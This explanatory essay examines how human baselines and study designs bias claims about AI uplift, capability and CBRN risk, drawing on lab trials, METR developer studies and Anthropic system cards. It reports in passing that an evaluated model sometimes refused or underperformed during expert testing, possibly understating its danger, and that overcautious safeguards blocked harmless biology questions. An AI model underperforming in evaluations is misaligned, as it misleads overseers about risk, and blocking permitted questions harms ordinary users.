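A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem to Active Site's. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave employees without laboratory experience a common three-day biology task. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 completed it on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, chance would put at least three of those four in the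 AI group 26% of the time.

After a second attempt, the AI group's total was four. The paper gives the control group's total as three, although the attempts it describes add up to two. The researchers also offered expert help to anyone who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups. They concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because people without AI could mostly do it.

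A much larger study by Amazon had people write plans instead of working in a laboratory. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with limited training to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had AI from the start, one never had it, and one made a plan with an ordinary search engine on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used AI.

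Comparing the third group's two plans favours AI, because people usually improve a plan when they get another day to work on it. Nobody revised a plan without AI, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the extra day. McDuff and colleagues avoided this problem by giving half the internists in their study search engines instead of AI for the second attempt.

To guard against false alarms, Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, but that doesn't show that AI added nothing to the other three types.

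### Software developers with and without AI

In software, researchers have mostly asked whether AI makes skilled people faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 developers working on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose for each one whether AI was allowed, so each developer worked under both conditions.

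Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. A survey of the same developers would have wrongly found that AI saved time.

Developers in the control condition could still use search engines, which sometimes rely on AI. Screen recordings showed three cases of banned AI use in 54 recordings, and developers didn't use AI in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. By the formula above, these rates would shrink the measured effect by about a fifth, but they couldn't turn a saving into a loss.

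The result depends heavily on the developers, who knew their projects extremely well. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Peng and colleagues, in which developers with AI wrote a simple web server in 56% less time. Writing a simple web server is a standard exercise, and the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training.

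METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer AI tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones took part.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

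METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

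Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, an average of 23%. If the developer keeps half of those 40 out of the experiment, the average saving on the remaining 80 tasks is about 16%. Random assignment can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that enter the experiment.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the times without AI would look too short. Others ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

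METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The developers' own estimates can't provide that figure, given how wrong they were in the first trial. METR could instead assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from holding back individual tasks, but it would make recruiting even harder and require more developers for the same precision.

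### Other biases that hide uplift

AI models can improve faster than researchers can run a trial. In an essay for METR, one of the organisers of Active Site's trial notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. The AI group got GPT-5 only on day 28 of 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so it did most of its work with older models.

Those models often gave bad advice, according to a later analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) conclude in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only thing holding the novices back. They also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to current models, though only another trial could show how much the better advice would help novices.

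A study can also underestimate what a model can add if its users are unskilled. In Active Site's trial, some people hardly used the AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed it a picture, although pictures might have helped it spot problems. But more practice might not have helped much, since people who used the AI more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

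Whether unskilled use counts as a bias depends on the claim. A study of what typical novices gain today should include their mistakes, but it would underestimate what a determined person could do after months of practice. Users' skills will also change, so a larger uplift in a later trial could come from better models or more skilled users. Standard sets of tasks would at least keep the difficulty constant from one trial to the next. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes them among the solutions gathered from interviews with 16 people who work on such studies.

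When almost nobody can finish a task, even a large relative gain is hard to detect. By the sample-size formula, a study needs about 80 people per group to detect a doubling from 20% to 40%, but about 2,300 per group to detect one from 1% to 2%. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a long task into parts and letting everyone attempt each part, even if they failed the one before. Active Site's participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so nearly a third of the AI group and almost half of the control group could not try it.

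## What biased comparisons do to capability and risk claims

A biased comparison can ruin one decision and leave another unaffected. Suppose a hospital and an AI company's safety team both read a study of whether a system is as good as human experts. The hospital is deciding whether to let the system work without specialists. The safety team is deciding whether to add safeguards in case criminals use it in place of an expert. For either of them, acting is worthwhile if the probability that the AI matches the experts is above

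cost of acting when it doesn't / (cost of acting when it doesn't + cost of not acting when it does).

A hospital needs to be at least 90% sure that a system is adequate before relying on it, if relying on an inadequate system is nine times as bad as passing up a good one. When leaving a dangerous system unprotected is 99 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, a safety team should add safeguards once the probability that the system is dangerous reaches 1%.

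| Study design | Apparent probability that the AI matches experts | Hospital | Safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 40% | Keeps its specialists | Adds safeguards |
| Experts do worse than they would at work | 95% | Uses the AI alone | Adds safeguards |
| Experts look better than they are | 0.5% | Keeps its specialists | Adds none |

A comparison that makes experts look worse than they are misleads only the hospital, while one that makes them look better misleads only the safety team. The hospital's mistake can be large. The cataract software was 98% accurate in the early test but 87% accurate in the later trial, so a clinic that trusted the early test would have expected 20 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients and got 130.

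Needless safeguards also make AI less useful. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, redirects requests on some sensitive topics to an older, weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests, though they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous and the safeguards triggered in 4% of sessions, at most one in 400 of the sessions that triggered them would be dangerous.

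*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August. R&D World notes that this is a relative reduction for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, and that Anthropic published no absolute rate. The blocks could have fallen from 20% of such questions to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. They show that overcautious safeguards keep ordinary users from getting answers to harmless questions, though there is no sign that a biased human baseline caused them.

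### Human comparisons in Anthropic's safety assessments

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which name the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards, and system cards, which report each new model's test results. Many of the capability thresholds in the frameworks refer to human ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a system that could do a junior AI researcher's job as high-risk.

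Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, covers two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. The table lists the main human comparisons in the card, including one for AI research.

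| Task | Human comparison | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | 58% |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | 57 people from the top of the US job market | Above the 75th percentile |
| Planning a defence against a crop disease | Specialist and generalist biologists, all with the model | Specialists only slightly ahead |
| AI research | Anthropic's own research staff | Not close to replacing them |

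The virology experts had at most 30 minutes per question, so their average probably understates what they could do. But even if more time had doubled it to 44%, the model would still have been well ahead. The bias also matters little to the decision to apply safeguards, because Anthropic doesn't rely on this test alone. It says it can't be sure whether the model crosses CB-1, and applies the safeguards as a precaution.

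In the RNA test, the bias may have favored the people instead. They had up to two or three hours, while the model had two hours of computing time and could process a million tokens (short pieces of text). An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates that the people received two to ten times the resources. It prices a million tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, which would make the ratio 6 to 15 if people used all their time. The model might have scored higher with a bigger budget, and in a safety assessment, underestimating a model's ability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

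Anthropic tried a longer version, with 24 hours and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. However, Mythos 5.1 also received reports on eight earlier attempts by another model, so the extra budget may not explain the improvement.

Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers" at this task is slightly too strong. The model's average was above the 75th percentile for design and above the 90th for prediction, but the card doesn't report that it passed Anthropic's higher benchmark, the best person's performance, on either.

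### Evidence that a danger is present or absent

A test that reliably rules out a dangerous capability may be poor evidence that a model has one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems on which science undergraduates score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill. Because the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work, a model that scores higher may or may not have that skill and needs further tests.

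If a developer runs further tests only on models that outscore a group of undergraduates, an error in the undergraduates' score can lead to unnecessary testing or to too little. If the undergraduates rushed and got only 45%, a model that scored 50% would be given further tests it didn't need. But if the developer happened to recruit unusually good undergraduates who scored 75%, a model that scored 70% would not get the further tests it should have had.

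Anthropic describes its RNA test as "necessary but insufficient" evidence of the ability to design new biological sequences. A low score would have been reassuring, but Mythos 5.1 scored well, so the test can't rule out the danger. Anthropic's conclusion that the model doesn't cross the CB-2 threshold therefore rests mainly on the judgement of people who used it. They found that it had few new ideas, made overoptimistic plans and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

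This is weaker evidence than a low score on an easy test. The outside review agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross CB-2, but notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third rated it zero. The review also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

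Most of these people used an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual safeguards but still sometimes refused or underperformed. This may have made the model look safer than it is. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in this version than in the final model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

In the crop-disease exercise, one of the three teams with only generalists beat one of the two teams with specialists on every measure. But every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it, but this is weak evidence, since METR's programmers were badly wrong about how much AI had helped them.

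Showing that something can't happen also takes many attempts. If ten teams try a dangerous task with AI and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). It takes 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%. Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI, but for a similar reason it couldn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate.

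Readers should first check whether anything held the people back if the claim is that a danger is present. If the claim is that the danger is absent, they should check whether anything held the AI back or made the people look unusually strong.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria, and a developer's report on a model can earn one point, half a point or nothing on each. For full credit on human baselines, the developer must report the margin of error on the human score, the tools participants could use, how it motivated them and how long they typically spent on a question. The developer should also disclose problems such as signs of low effort, because a poorly motivated group can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

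The report itself has to include these details. The Mythos 5.1 card would not meet this requirement, because it gives the virology experts' average but refers readers to earlier system cards for a description of the test.

Developers should say which scores would indicate that a danger is present or absent, and whether they decided this before running the test. Otherwise they could move the threshold after seeing the result. If they have no human baseline, they need another point of reference, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. Comparing each model only with the previous one is risky, because small increases that don't look alarming individually can add up to a serious danger.

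STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could get full marks for an unfair human baseline by describing it honestly, but outsiders would then have the information to spot the unfairness.

### How errors in human times move forecast dates

Forecasters often extend METR's time horizons into the future to estimate when AI will be able to do, say, a month-long project. If METR's human times are all too long by a factor *k*, the true horizon is the measured one divided by *k*. AI then reaches every milestone later than the chart suggests, by

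delay = log₂(*k*) × doubling time.

| Human times too long by a factor of | Doublings | Delay if horizons double every 3.6 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| 18 | 4.2 | 15 months | 29 months |

The largest gap METR found between contractors and the maintainers of its own code was a factor of 18, which is probably far too big for the whole set of tasks. At the current rate of growth, a tenfold error moves a forecast date by only about a year. A year's difference could matter a great deal to a company deciding which safeguards to build next, but much less to a government deciding whether to prepare at all.

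An error that grows with task length is worse because it also changes the doubling time, which makes forecasts less accurate the further ahead they go. Suppose a measured horizon of 40 hours is correct today, but METR increasingly overestimates the length of longer tasks, so that the true doubling time is 4.5 months instead of 3.6. AI would reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 25 months rather than 20, and 20,000 hours in 40 months rather than 32.

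Researchers could correct a constant error by timing better-matched people on a sample of short tasks and shifting every date by the same amount. If the error grows with task length, they would have to time people on the longest tasks, which costs far more.

### Outdated models and forecasts that were too slow

Much of the academic literature instead makes AI look worse than it is. *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, identified 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points below the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

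That figure is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place, so the audit usually assumes they were run about six months before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. If other researchers ran their tests earlier than the audit assumes, the larger figure exaggerates how outdated their models were. But researchers who report dates may also take more care to choose a good model.

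About half the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. Only 21% of the papers on reasoning models (which can work through a problem before answering) report whether that feature was on. The audit didn't rerun any tests, so it can't show how many conclusions a better model would have changed. It also didn't confirm that papers testing models further behind the best ones reach more negative conclusions.

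Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. They were predicting METR's own figure, so a constant error in the human times can't explain their underestimate.

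Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

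Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports better results for an earlier set of forecasts. The median forecast for the FrontierMath mathematics test at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were fairly close on most other tests, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his panel, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends partly on which forecasters are counted, just as a human baseline depends on which people are tested.

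Todd's examples aren't independent of one another either. He attributes many of his own misses to one cause, his uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. The examples are still a good reason not to treat every flaw in a comparison as evidence that AI is progressing slowly.

### How to word a claim

A claim about AI and humans should name the people, the conditions and the date. "AI outperforms virologists" could become:

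In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists had averaged 22% on questions from their own specialities, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from AI or colleagues.

A safety claim should include the same details about the people who looked for the danger. For example, "Mythos 5.1 can't replace a top weapons specialist" is too strong. A more accurate claim is that none of a small group of experts who tried an earlier version in 2026 rated its help as equal to a world-leading expert's.

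The date of a claim such as "Claude doesn't cross CB-2" matters because models and thresholds change, so the claim could refer to different models and different definitions of CB-2. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automating AI research, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next models on 9 November, about two months after the 5.1 card.

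Writers should also keep their source's degree of certainty. R&D World writes that Anthropic's card "notes that it has CB-1 capabilities", referring to Fable 5.1, the version of the same model with safeguards. In the card, Anthropic says only that the model may have these capabilities and that the company treats it as if it does.

For a time horizon, the claim should include the success rate and the kind of task. "Claude Opus 4.6 can do 12 hours of work" could become:

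In METR's tests in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% chance of success on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people new to the code about 12 hours. The 95% interval for that time was 5 to 66 hours.
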